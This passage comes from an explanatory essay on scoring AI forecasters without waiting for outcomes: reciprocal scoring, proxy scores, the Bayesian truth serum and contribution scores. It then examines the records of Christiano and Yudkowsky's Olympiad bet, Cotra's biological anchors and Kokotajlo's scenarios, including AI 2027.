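Some assumptions are too close to the mechanism for their failure to excuse a miss. If Rosa believes that capable AI leads employers to cut staff, most of her claim is that they will do so in ordinary times. An organiser should ask her to state separately which failure would make her give up the mechanism. If she can't name one, her forecasts may still be accurate, but nobody can tell from her record whether the mechanism is the reason.

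Forecasters can't list every event that could upset a forecast, since a war or an epidemic could upset almost any of them, but they can set aside a probability for unlisted events. Suppose Rosa sets aside 10% on each of 20 independent forecasts, and later blames unlisted events for six misses. If 10% was right, the chance of six or more such misses is about 1%. Either she underestimated how often unlisted events upset her forecasts, or some of the misses she blamed on them were failures of her mechanism.

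## Scoring forecasters by the judgments of other people

Testing a mechanism against a forecaster's hits and misses requires outcomes, and many of the AI questions people care about most won't have any for decades. With intersubjective scoring, an organiser can instead compare her number with other people's on the day she gives it. Because the score doesn't depend on the outcome, a lucky result can't improve it, but a forecaster who sees something everyone else has missed will score badly.

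### Reciprocal scoring

In reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring*, forecasters try to predict each other's forecasts. The organiser divides people with strong records into two teams that cannot communicate. Each person gives a forecast, p, and pays a penalty of

(p − m)²

where m is the median forecast of the other team. The smaller the penalty, the larger her prize. The method works for a question about the year 2100, or about a policy that no government will ever adopt, because the organiser needs only the two teams' answers.

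It isn't obvious why people should answer honestly under this rule. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century. They can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. Once they all choose the same number, whichever it is, nobody gains by changing. But if two of them know that the third always does the modelling, and all three expect careful work to lead to the same number, the other two can win only by doing the modelling as well. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a 2021 commentary on the method, calls the accurate answer a Schelling point, an answer people converge on because each expects the others to choose it.

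The paper also has a more general model, in which a forecaster cares about being right as well as about the prize. Her best answer is then

(t × her own belief + s × the forecast she expects from others) / (t + s)

where t is the weight she puts on the truth and s the weight she puts on the prize. If everyone's information is independent and equally likely to err in either direction, and she knows nothing else about the others, her own belief is also her best guess at their forecasts. She therefore reports what she believes.

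An AI forecaster who knows that she disagrees with most people may do best to shade her answer toward theirs. Suppose she believes that a model has a 60% chance of passing a test and expects the other team to say 10%. If she cares equally about the truth and the prize for matching that team, her best answer is 35%. If she cares four times as much about the prize, it is 20%. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records on many subjects have little reason to expect bias from each other. Their reply is less reassuring for AI, where superforecasters' published forecasts have been too low several times.

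A forecaster may also ignore evidence that she thinks the other team hasn't seen. The proposed remedy is large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But if each has only a 1% chance, that rises to about 61%. Even when someone finds the article, it must change enough minds to move the team's median.

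Forecasters could still be lazy, and two friends on opposite teams could cheat by coordinating their answers. Karger and colleagues suggest keeping team membership anonymous, using more than two teams, and having outside judges rate the forecasters' rationales for creativity, logic and factual accuracy.

### What the experiments tested

In June 2021, Karger's team recruited 1,284 people online to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including oil prices, COVID-19 cases in India and the temperature in New York. The team randomly assigned them to three groups. In one group, people competed for $100 prizes for accuracy. In another, $100 prizes went to the people whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters. In the third, a lottery decided who won.

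The table gives the median error in each group, in standard deviations from the average error of the lottery group. Lower numbers are better.

| Prize for | Error of the central forecast | Error across the whole range given |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Luck in a lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

On the first measure, people who tried to match the superforecasters were as accurate as people who tried to be right. On the second, they were slightly worse, and chance would not easily explain the difference (p = 0.03). They spent about as long on the survey and consulted about as many sources as the group offered prizes for accuracy.

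*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a 2024 review, notes that this design was closer to another method, proxy scoring, than to reciprocal scoring. The superforecasters were competing for accuracy, so people had good reason to expect honest answers from them. In a tournament about the year 2100, the panel would also be guessing what other people would say. The experiment therefore shows that trying to match good forecasters can motivate people about as well as trying to be right, at least on questions that resolve within a month.

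A second study, in August 2020, was closer to the real method. Two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year and the next, and how much each of 13 policies or combinations of policies would reduce the number. Although the teams had no contact, they ranked the policies in much the same order, with rank correlations of 0.83 for 2020 and 0.85 for 2021.

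The teams agreed, but their basic forecast was much too low. Their combined median was 280,000 deaths in 2020, and the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The teams may still have judged the policies well, since comparing policies depends on the differences between death totals. But nobody can check this directly, because nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy that the government didn't adopt.

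After the study, 12 of the 19 participants who completed an anonymous survey said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, though the average difference between report and belief was only about 15%.

### Predicting other people in the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring for long-run questions. Participants gave their own forecasts and, separately, predicted what superforecasters and experts would say. Asking for both improves on the original method, because a participant who disagrees with everyone else can record her own view and still compete for the prize for predicting theirs.

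People who were better at predicting other people's judgments tended to give lower estimates of catastrophic risk. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, superforecasters in the top fifth on this skill put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 0.4%, compared with 7% in the bottom fifth. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that people who predict others well plausibly understand their opponents' arguments best, which would justify giving their low estimates extra weight.

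A simpler explanation is that low estimates went with good predictions of others because most people gave low estimates. Suppose the median estimate is 1% and everyone assumes that other people agree with them. A participant who says 1% will predict the median perfectly, and one who says 30% will miss it by 29 points, even if neither has understood anyone else's argument. To separate the two explanations, researchers could look only at participants whose own forecasts were far from the median and see which of them knew they were far from it.

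There is also little evidence that the participants with low estimates were better forecasters in general, since the Forecasting Research Institute found only a weak link between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk.

### Proxy scores

A proxy score uses a crowd's forecast in place of the outcome. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) set out the theory in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* and tested it on a large tournament about world politics. For a yes-or-no question, the simplest version is the squared distance

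(p − c)²

where c is the average or some other combination of the crowd's forecasts. Nobody has to predict anyone else, so an organiser can calculate it from forecasts that people have already made.

Another version asks what Brier penalty the forecaster should expect if the crowd's probability is right. It is

c(1 − p)² + (1 − c)p² = (p − c)² + c(1 − c)

In their slides *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021) illustrate the calculation with the question of whether Himmelstein will finish his dissertation before the end of 2022. He says 15% and a crowd of experts says 25%. His penalty will be 0.72 if he finishes in time and 0.02 if he doesn't, so his expected penalty, using the crowd's probabilities, is about 0.20. The last term of the formula, c(1 − c), is the same for everyone who answers the question, so the two versions rank people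 identically if they answer the same questions at the same time.

Scoring forecasts against a crowd's forecast can identify the better forecaster sooner than scoring them against the outcome. Suppose an event has a 60% chance, and Simon says 60% while Tara says 90%. If the event happens, Tara's Brier penalty is 0.01 and Simon's is 0.16, so Tara, the worse forecaster, scores better on a single question six times out of ten. Over many such questions Simon would score better, with an average penalty of 0.24 to Tara's 0.33. But if the crowd says 55%, the squared distances from its forecast are 0.0025 for Simon and 0.12 for Tara, so the organiser can tell straight away that Simon is better. The crowd's forecast only has to be below 75%, halfway between Simon's and Tara's, to favour Simon.

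*Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* makes the same argument with a simulation and tests it on 894 people. Comparing their forecasts with the crowd's forecasts measured their ability more efficiently than comparing them with the outcomes.

### How well these scores predict accuracy

The measured correlations are high for this subject. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) analysed 515 people who had worked alone in the Good Judgment Project. The study split each person's questions at random into two sets and tested how well various facts about the forecasters predicted their accuracy. The last column of the table below converts each correlation into the chance of picking the more accurate of two people, using the bell-curve formula from the discussion of written rationales.

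| What the organiser knows | Correlation with accuracy | Chance of picking the better forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the other set of questions | 0.74 | 77% |
| Distance from the crowd on the other set | 0.60 | 70% |
| The same, using first forecasts only | 0.52 | 67% |
| Score on intelligence tests | 0.27 | 59% |
| Score on a political knowledge test | 0.10 | 53% |

The study by Witkowski and colleagues gives a similar figure. When proxy scores were based on 30 questions, the forecaster with the better score was also more accurate on new questions in about 65% of pairs.

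Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho ran an experiment in which everyone forecast the same events at the same times, which removed some of the usual complications. In five rounds, three weeks apart, 175 people answered 11 questions on topics such as the 2020 US election, the price of Bitcoin and COVID-19 cases. Across all the questions, the proxy scores had a correlation of 0.66 with accuracy. They then divided the questions into sets of five and six in all 462 possible ways, and used the proxy scores from one set to predict accuracy on the other. The average correlation was about 0.44, nearly as high as when they used accuracy on the first set as the predictor instead.

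In *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023) report that a few people chosen by their proxy scores, or even one, can approach the accuracy of a much larger crowd, though they did not exceed it. The benefit came mainly from excluding people prone to large errors, and the scores were better at identifying poor forecasters than at separating good ones from the best. An organiser could use the scores to remove careless AI forecasters from a panel, but shouldn't expect them to identify the rare one that is better than all the others.

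A poster by Helmer (2024) also reports a strong connection between how well people predict others' forecasts and how accurate their own forecasts are. As with the 2022 tournament, this could be partly because people whose forecasts are near the middle assume that others agree with them.

All these methods need a fair number of forecasts from each person. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* notes that intersubjective scoring removes the wait for outcomes but normally requires a large sample of formal forecasts. An organiser can learn little this way about a commentator who has published only three predicted dates for human-level AI. The correlations come mostly from questions about politics, prices and epidemics, and they depend on the crowd being more accurate than most of its members.

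### The Bayesian truth serum

Scoring people by their distance from a crowd will always count against a minority. In 2004, Drazen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed a method that can favour one. His Bayesian truth serum asks people for their own answer and for the share of people they expect to give each answer. The score for an answer is

log(share who gave it / share that people predicted)

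where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. People earn additional points for predicting the shares accurately.

In an invented example, an organiser asks 100 AI researchers whether any model will pass a certain test by December. Thirty say yes and expect 40% of the group to agree with them. The other 70 say no and expect only 10% to say yes. The geometric mean of the predictions for "yes" is about 15%, but 30% gave that answer, so the score for "yes" is log(0.30/0.15), or about 0.68. The score for "no" is −0.13, because it was slightly less common than people predicted.

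The method rewards honesty because a person's own opinion is evidence of what others think. Someone who believes a model will pass has probably seen things that persuaded other people too, so she should expect "yes" to be more common than the group predicts. The proof assumes that everyone has the same prior beliefs and that the group is large, though later researchers have adapted the method for small groups.

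Prelec and his colleagues have also used the two questions to choose an answer instead of scoring people. Their "surprisingly popular" method picks the answer that more people gave than was predicted, which in the example is "yes", even though 70% said no. Scientific American's *Hive Mind* reports that the method can find the correct answer when the majority is wrong. This might happen in AI if the 30 researchers who said yes had seen an unpublished result and knew that most of their colleagues had not.

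But they might instead have read the same mistaken blog post. If the other 70 hadn't heard of it, the answers and predictions could be the same, and "yes" would again be surprisingly popular. In an account published by MIT, Prelec says the method works when the crowd has enough information to determine the right answer. On a question about AI in 2040, nobody can know in advance whether the crowd does.

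### What a gap between the scores can reveal

Carla gave an 80% chance that a model would pass, and one did, because of a training method she had never heard of. Her Brier penalty was 0.04, compared with 0.16 for informed opinion, which was at 60%. Her squared distance from informed opinion was also 0.04, but it would have been the same if no model had passed. A colleague who gave 62% would have had a squared distance of 0.0004. Carla would therefore rank above this colleague on the outcome and below them on distance from informed opinion, and the lucky breakthrough affects only the outcome ranking.

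Organisers should look for differences like this in people's ranks, because the two penalties aren't directly comparable in size. A forecaster who ranks much higher on outcomes than on distance either knew something the crowd didn't or was lucky, so her rationale deserves a closer reading. One who ranks much lower on outcomes probably shared the crowd's mistakes or was unlucky.

Agreement between the rankings doesn't show that a forecaster's reasons are good. Anyone who can see the crowd's forecast can copy it and get a perfect proxy score. Organisers can prevent this by scoring each person's first forecast, made before anyone sees the others' answers. Even then, a forecaster may arrive at the crowd's number through two large errors that cancel out, and the errors wouldn't show up in either score.

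### The forecaster who is alone and right

Suppose a crowd gives an event a 10% chance and a forecaster named Petra gives it 60%.

| | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd's Brier penalty | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Petra's Brier penalty | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Petra's squared distance from the crowd | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Petra and Quentin both gave the event a 60% chance, and it happened. Petra had worked out that a new training method would make it likely, while Quentin just adds 50 points to whatever other people say about AI. They have the same outcome score, the same distance from the crowd, and the same gap between those two scores. Comparing the scores identifies both as worth studying, but it doesn't help us decide which of them had insight and which was lucky.

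The proxy score can also reverse the correct ranking when the crowd's forecast is too low. If the event happens, forecasts further above the crowd's get better Brier scores but worse proxy scores. With the superforecasters' 2.3% for Olympiad gold as the crowd's forecast, someone who said 60% would have had a squared distance of 0.33 and a Brier penalty of 0.16, while someone who said 2% would have had a squared distance of almost zero and a Brier penalty of 0.96.

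Adding people to the crowd doesn't solve this. If everyone shares an error b, and their individual errors are independent with variance v, the expected squared error of the average of n people is

b² + v/n

With a shared error of 30 percentage points and individual errors of about 20 points, the expected squared error of the group's average is 0.094 for ten people and 0.090 for a thousand. Adding people reduces only the part that comes from individual errors. The forecasts of COVID-19 deaths suggest that a second team doesn't remove the shared error either if its members read the same articles and make the same assumptions as the first.

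Reciprocal scoring may do more harm here than proxy scoring if forecasters give only one number. Proxy scoring at least leaves Petra's 60% on the record. If the organiser pays her to match the other team, she has a reason to write 10% instead. If she did, nobody could tell later that she had expected the event, and her reasons for expecting it would probably be missing too.

### Choosing a better comparison

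One reply to this objection is to correct for the crowd's errors when scoring forecasters against its answers. Surrogate scoring rules, which the computer scientist Yang Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, treat the crowd's answer as a noisy version of the truth and adjust the scores for its estimated error rate. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that, across 14 datasets, these scores correlated slightly more strongly with accuracy than proxy scores did. For AI, an organiser might estimate the crowd's error rate from resolved questions. But if the correction simply adjusts for people having been too cautious about AI, it will favour forecasters who tend to predict fast progress, and it will be wrong once the crowd is no longer too cautious.

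The organiser can also choose the reference group more carefully, although it is hard to know in advance which group will be closer to the truth. On the 2022 tournament's MATH question, someone who said 30% would have had a squared distance of 0.043 from the superforecasters' 9.3% and 0.007 from the experts' 21.4%. Reporting the distance from several groups is safer than choosing one, because readers can see how much a score depends on the choice.

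A later crowd forecast is often a better reference than one from the time of the original prediction. Atanasov and Himmelstein mention using a later one as a possible improvement to proxy scores. If Petra says 60% in January and the crowd moves from 10% to 45% by June, her squared distance from the crowd falls from 0.25 to 0.02, while the squared distance for someone who said 10% rises from zero to 0.12. Petra gets some credit before the question resolves, but so does Quentin, and the crowd may have moved because of news unrelated to Petra's reasons.

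Another option is a contribution score, which compares the crowd's accuracy with and without a given person and so rewards information that other people lack. If 19 people say 10% and Petra says 60%, she raises the average to 12.5%. This cuts the crowd's squared-error penalty from 0.81 to 0.77 if the event happens, and raises it from 0.01 to 0.016 if it doesn't. On average she improves the crowd's score if the true chance is more than about 11%, so she can earn credit for a forecast that was far too high. Contribution scores also depend on outcomes, so luck can again affect them.

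### Predicting rivals and persuading them

Comparisons between rival groups are more likely to separate Petra from Quentin. Karger and colleagues describe a proposal by the political scientist Peter Scoblic and others, who identified four schools of thought about China and argued that the best forecasters could predict each school's forecasts. For AI, the organiser could ask people to predict the median forecasts of two groups, one that expects fast progress and one that expects slow progress.

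Suppose those medians are 70% and 10%. Petra predicts that they are 65% and 12%, and Quentin predicts 60% and 50%. Petra and Quentin gave the same forecast for the event itself, but the average squared error of their predictions of the medians is 0.0015 for Petra and 0.085 for Quentin. Petra evidently knows what the sceptics think and disagrees with them, while Quentin may not have realised how far apart the groups are. This makes it somewhat more likely that Petra has considered the case against her view.

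But she could have learned the medians from a published survey without knowing the arguments behind them. A harder test is to ask what each group would forecast if an assumption changed. If spending on computing power tripled, would the sceptics move from 10% to 15% or to 50%? To answer, she has to know how much of their doubt depends on their assumptions about spending. Even if she answers correctly, she might be wrong about AI, since a person can understand an opposing argument and reject it for a bad reason.

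The organiser can have rivals judge rationales as well as numbers. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) proposed in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasters predict how others will rate the insight of an explanation, or how useful a question would be for settling a dispute. In an AI tournament, sceptics could read Petra's and Quentin's rationales without seeing their forecasts, rate each one for insight, and then give a new forecast of their own. Petra and Quentin would predict those ratings beforehand. Unlike grading against a rubric, this tests whether people who want to reject the reasons find them at all convincing.

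If sceptics raise their forecasts from 10% to 25% after reading about the new training method, Petra had an argument that the crowd hadn't taken into account. Quentin's rule of adding 50 points probably wouldn't change their forecasts unless he could show that it had worked on earlier questions. The ratings come before the outcome, so Petra's success can't influence them.

Rivals are biased judges who may reject a good argument or accept a persuasive but wrong one, so the organiser should ask sceptics for more than a rating. They can mark the claim in Petra's rationale that they find least believable and say what result would make them accept it. If she has predicted that a small model trained with the new method will match one ten times its size by June, the outcome can count as evidence for or against her reasons, whatever the crowd thought of them.

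## Four AI forecasting records examined for their reasons

Most of the best-known AI forecasts appeared on blogs or in long reports, where no organiser asked the forecasters for intermediate predictions. So readers have to work out from old posts what each forecaster thought would cause what, and compare that with later events.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on Olympiad gold

The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky have long disagreed about how AI will develop. Christiano expects fairly gradual progress as investment grows, while Yudkowsky expects sudden jumps. In November 2021 they looked for a question on which these views led to different forecasts, and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano (2022) set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at any contest from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky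 gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth.

Neither man explained his number in much detail. Yudkowsky thought that theorem-proving programs might lack only one technique, as Go programs had before AlphaGo. But when someone told him that the forecast on the site Metaculus was about 8%, he replied that his own figure was at least 16%, and he later said he had doubled the site's forecast. Christiano considered how a very good theorem-proving program would do on ten past Olympiads. He could picture it winning gold in two, thought gold would be tough but possible in four, and thought it would probably fail in the other four.

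In 2025, before that year's contest, he gave a fuller account in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a Manifold prediction market about the bet. He had mainly worried that a traditional theorem prover would win gold in a year when solving four problems was enough. He had thought a language model very unlikely to be able to solve hard, unusual problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

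In July 2025 an AI won gold. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that its Gemini Deep Think model had solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, and that the Olympiad's graders had marked the answers. OpenAI reported the same score. Christiano confirmed that the event had happened. Both forecasts were poor, with Brier penalties of 0.85 for Christiano and 0.71 for Yudkowsky, but both were better than the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% in the 2022 tournament.

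Christiano had said in advance that a win by an AI would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit, doubling the odds on his view, because Yudkowsky had given it a 16% chance and Christiano 8%. If no AI had won, Christiano would have gained about an eighth of a bit, since his 92% was only slightly more than Yudkowsky's 84%. He added that neither of them had thought about the question very carefully, so readers could reasonably update less.

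The way the medal was won gives Yudkowsky less credit than that. In the original exchange, Christiano said that if an AI won gold, there was only a 20% chance that it would solve all six problems. He guessed that Yudkowsky would say 50% or more. Yudkowsky never gave a figure, but with 50% the chance of a gold medal without a perfect paper would have been

Christiano: 0.08 × 0.8 = 0.064

Yudkowsky: 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.080

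The ratio is now 1.25, or about a third of a bit, instead of 2. Christiano had also written that he would update less if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problems.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains why winning a medal that year was an unusually weak test. A coach of the US team rates Olympiad problems for difficulty on a scale where 50 is "brutal". The five problems the models solved were rated 25 or less, and the sixth was rated 50. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had as many problems rated 25 or less. AI systems had already solved harder problems than these five. Deep Think solved one rated 30 in May, and Google's AlphaProof solved one rated 40 in 2024. Epoch AI concludes that the new models had mainly become more reliable, since they had one attempt at each problem and wrote five proofs without a logical gap.

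Christiano was therefore fairly accurate about what machines would find hard. AlphaProof's four solutions in 2024 were close to what he had expected, and the problem that no model solved in 2025 was a hard one in combinatorics. He was wrong about which kind of system would succeed. He had expected a specialised prover to be the strongest contender, but the winners were language models writing proofs in ordinary prose. OpenAI's researchers credited new general techniques, including one that few people had believed in, which sounds more like Yudkowsky's missing technique.

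People who followed the result disagreed about whether it was a jump. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that prediction markets had thought gold unlikely that year. It also quotes a mathematician who thought models able to solve 90-minute problems had arrived right on time, judging by METR's graph of the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Both views can be right, because a smooth trend in ability produces a sudden change in medals when it crosses the threshold for gold.

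The same post gives the median date that forecasters predicted for an AI gold medal, which was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 in July 2022, 2028 in July 2023 and 2026 in July 2024. Most of the change came in the first year, but this shift in opinion need not mean that AI itself had suddenly advanced.

Christiano had written that a gold medal would raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very rapid rise in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by 2.3. But he had also warned that the bet would provide little evidence about whether progress is gradual in fields that attract a lot of investment, because few people had invested in theorem proving. By 2025 the largest AI companies were competing in it, so the gold medal tested something different from what the two men had argued about in 2021.

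He was unusually frank about why his forecast missed. His first reaction had been that gold by 2025 was out of reach, and he raised his estimate within a week just from looking at old problems. He thought people overestimate the difficulty of tasks in their own domain, and he had been to the Olympiad himself in 2008. He also thought a wish to be consistent had kept his final estimate too low. Still, he did not think these biases were the main cause, because progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

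The result favours Yudkowsky's forecast and slightly supports his view that AI is hard to predict, but it is little evidence that progress comes in jumps. When the market resolved, one reader of Christiano's post said they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were". Readers could have learned much more from the 2025 contest if Yudkowsky and Christiano had each written down in 2021 how they expected AI to win a medal.

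### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra made a much more detailed forecast for the foundation Open Philanthropy, which had asked her when human-level AI would arrive. Her report's middle estimate was in the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) reviews her reasoning one input at a time.

Cotra asked how much computing power it would take to train such an AI, and how soon anyone would have that much. She answered the first question with a weighted average of estimates based on several "biological anchors", such as the computing power of a human brain or the total computation performed by all animal brains during evolution. For the second, she estimated growth in spending, the falling price of computing, and algorithmic progress, meaning methods that achieve the same result with less computing power. The product of these three is called effective computing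 power.

Nobody can score the forecast yet, since the 2050s are far away. Alexander calls the date about 20 years too late because most informed people now expect human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. This compares Cotra only with other forecasters, who could be wrong again. The forecast's inputs are a better test because six years of data are available for them.

Alexander takes his figures from John Crox's 2025 review of a later model by Tom Davidson, which built on Cotra's. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and on the price of computing. They did not account for companies training their best models for longer each year. Their largest error was estimating algorithmic progress at about 30% a year when it was about 200%. Overall, they expected effective computing power to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Crox's *Takeoff speeds update*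 (2025) gives a wider gap, with growth by a factor of about 12 a year against 2.5 in the original interactive version of Davidson's model.

Correcting one input at a time shows how much each error mattered. Alexander describes the required increase as about a trillionfold. The last column below is a simplified calculation that assumes constant growth, so its results differ from the report's own dates.

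| Inputs corrected | Yearly growth in effective computing power | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 times | 22 |
| Computing power only | 4.7 times | 18 |
| Algorithmic progress only | 8.3 times | 13 |
| Both | 10.7 times | 12 |

Both errors made progress look slower than it was, and the one about algorithms had the larger effect. Crox found that Davidson's model, with the corrected inputs, gave a date of around 2030.

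Cotra's notes show that she based the 30% mainly on one paper, which had measured how fast the computing power needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, was falling. It halved every 16 months, which is progress of about 68% a year. Cotra then lowered the estimate because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on an AI that doesn't exist yet. On a logarithmic scale, the paper's figure accounts for about 70% of the total error and her adjustment for the rest. Later research found that algorithmic progress can look ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

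Cotra had warned readers about this, writing in her report that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on it than on any other main input. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out this weakness at the time, though he thought the model depended even more on Moore's law, the long-running growth in the power of computer chips. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, later argued that Cotra was overconfident because she had used single values for uncertain inputs. Her report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

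The anchors are harder to judge. Alexander thinks that several were far off but that the highest and lowest cancelled out. Using only the most plausible anchor, a human brain working on tasks that take hours to days, barely changes the model's dates. He isn't sure whether the method worked as intended or Cotra was lucky.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, rejects this defence. It gives the example of a hypothetical economist whose average growth forecast looks sensible only because he balances a chance that Christ will return and end all work against a chance that aliens will bring advanced technology. Nobody would trust the rest of his forecast. The reply identifies a similar warning sign in Cotra's evolutionary anchor, where nematode worms perform over 90% of the computation.

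This objection is strong against the claim that averaging makes poor estimates reliable. Alexander's check also removes the high and low anchors together, so it can't show how much the final date depended on their balancing each other. But the economist analogy goes too far as a verdict on the whole report, because the growth inputs don't depend on the anchors, and several of them were good.

The two sides also disagree about whether Cotra missed a change in how AI improves. Yudkowsky had argued that some new approach would make her calculations irrelevant. Alexander thinks none has appeared, and that the main surprise, the arrival of reasoning models, was too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. The LessWrong reply argues that this was exactly the sort of change Yudkowsky meant, and points out that GPT-5 used less than ten times as much training computation as GPT-4,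 whereas each earlier version had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter there defends Cotra, arguing that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring people, so it can't replace growth in training for long.

Yudkowsky sums up his old reply to Cotra in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*. He told her that neither of them knew when AI would arrive, that her premises were clearly false and that, if she insisted on a direction for her error, her dates were too late. He now looks right about the direction. As Alexander notes, Yudkowsky had reasoned that AI would come sooner either because existing methods would produce results quickly or because people would find new ones. Yudkowsky gets credit for allowing for quick results from existing methods, but less for expecting new ones.

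A more damaging suspicion is that the calculation did not produce the date. One commenter on the LessWrong reply argues that any bureaucracy can get a sincere employee to write a 169-page report whose conclusion doesn't shock it. If so, a higher figure for algorithmic progress might have led to offsetting adjustments elsewhere. In 2022 Cotra brought her own median forward to 2040, which is some evidence against this. But opinion around her was moving the same way, so the change doesn't settle the matter.

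She has since made forecasts that are easier to check. For each of five kinds of task, she named one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026 and a harder one that she gave about a 20% chance. She graded all ten forecasts that August in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

Cotra's 2020 record is the opposite of epistemic luck, because her reasons were better than her result. Her headline date was probably wrong, but growth in computing power, the main cause she named, did drive progress. She also wrote down the faulty input, so readers could find it. This judgment would need revising if most progress after 2024 turned out to come from reasoning techniques her model did not cover.

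### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, wrote his forecast as a story instead. *What 2026 Looks Like*, published in August 2021, describes how AI might develop in each year from 2022 to 2026. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), in which Kokotajlo looks back at the essay, points out that it appeared before ChatGPT. He tried to make each year follow believably from the one before, so his reasons are in the sequence of events rather than in a single mechanism.

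*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), by a reader, grades 35 predictions for the first three years.

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

With half a point for each prediction in the middle column, the essay scores 83% for 2022, 70% for 2023 and 56% for 2024. We would expect a decline, since early mistakes in a story like this affect later years. The totals are impressive for such specific claims, but hard to interpret without knowing what other well-informed people would have written in 2021. The table gives the same credit for a prediction that everyone in the field would have made as for one that nobody else would have made. Kokotajlo also didn't give a probability for each claim, so we can't calculate a Brier score.

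Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) lists three misses in Kokotajlo's forecast. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. He expected AI to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but it first did so in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-written propaganda, which did not happen. The first two events came sooner than he predicted, so a habit of expecting everything to come early doesn't explain his record. The third miss suggests that he understood models' future abilities better than how people would use them. Three misses are too few to be sure of that, and Alexander, who chose them, admired the essay and helped write its successor.

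Kokotajlo published that successor, *AI 2027*, in April 2025 with Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its mechanism is much more explicit. AI becomes good enough at programming to speed up AI research, which produces better AI, and this loop leads to superhuman systems during 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland call themselves highly uncertain in their repost of the opening. The scenario is one path they found plausible, so readers shouldn't treat its dates as 50% forecasts.

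The scenario's main event is still in the future, but it also makes many numerical predictions for 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared them with what happened and found that progress on the measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months. One clear miss was on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, where *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best score at the end of the year was 80.9%.

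Extending the 65% pace puts the scenario's takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. The AI Futures Project expected growth in training computation and in the number of researchers to slow, so it moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. At the time, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of programming was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

Uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up the work of AI researchers, is the most important number for judging the mechanism. Replying to a reader, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high, because METR had not yet published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. The group thought uplift at the end of 2025 was about what it had originally estimated for the start of the year. It suggested that the grading was arguably too harsh, because uplift had risen a good deal over the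 year from a lower starting point.

The point about the rate of change is fair, but the level matters too. In the scenario, how much research speeds up depends on how much AI helps, so if that help arrives most of a year late, everything that depends on it does too. A benchmark score can be late without affecting anything else in the scenario, whereas an error in how much AI helps affects every later date.

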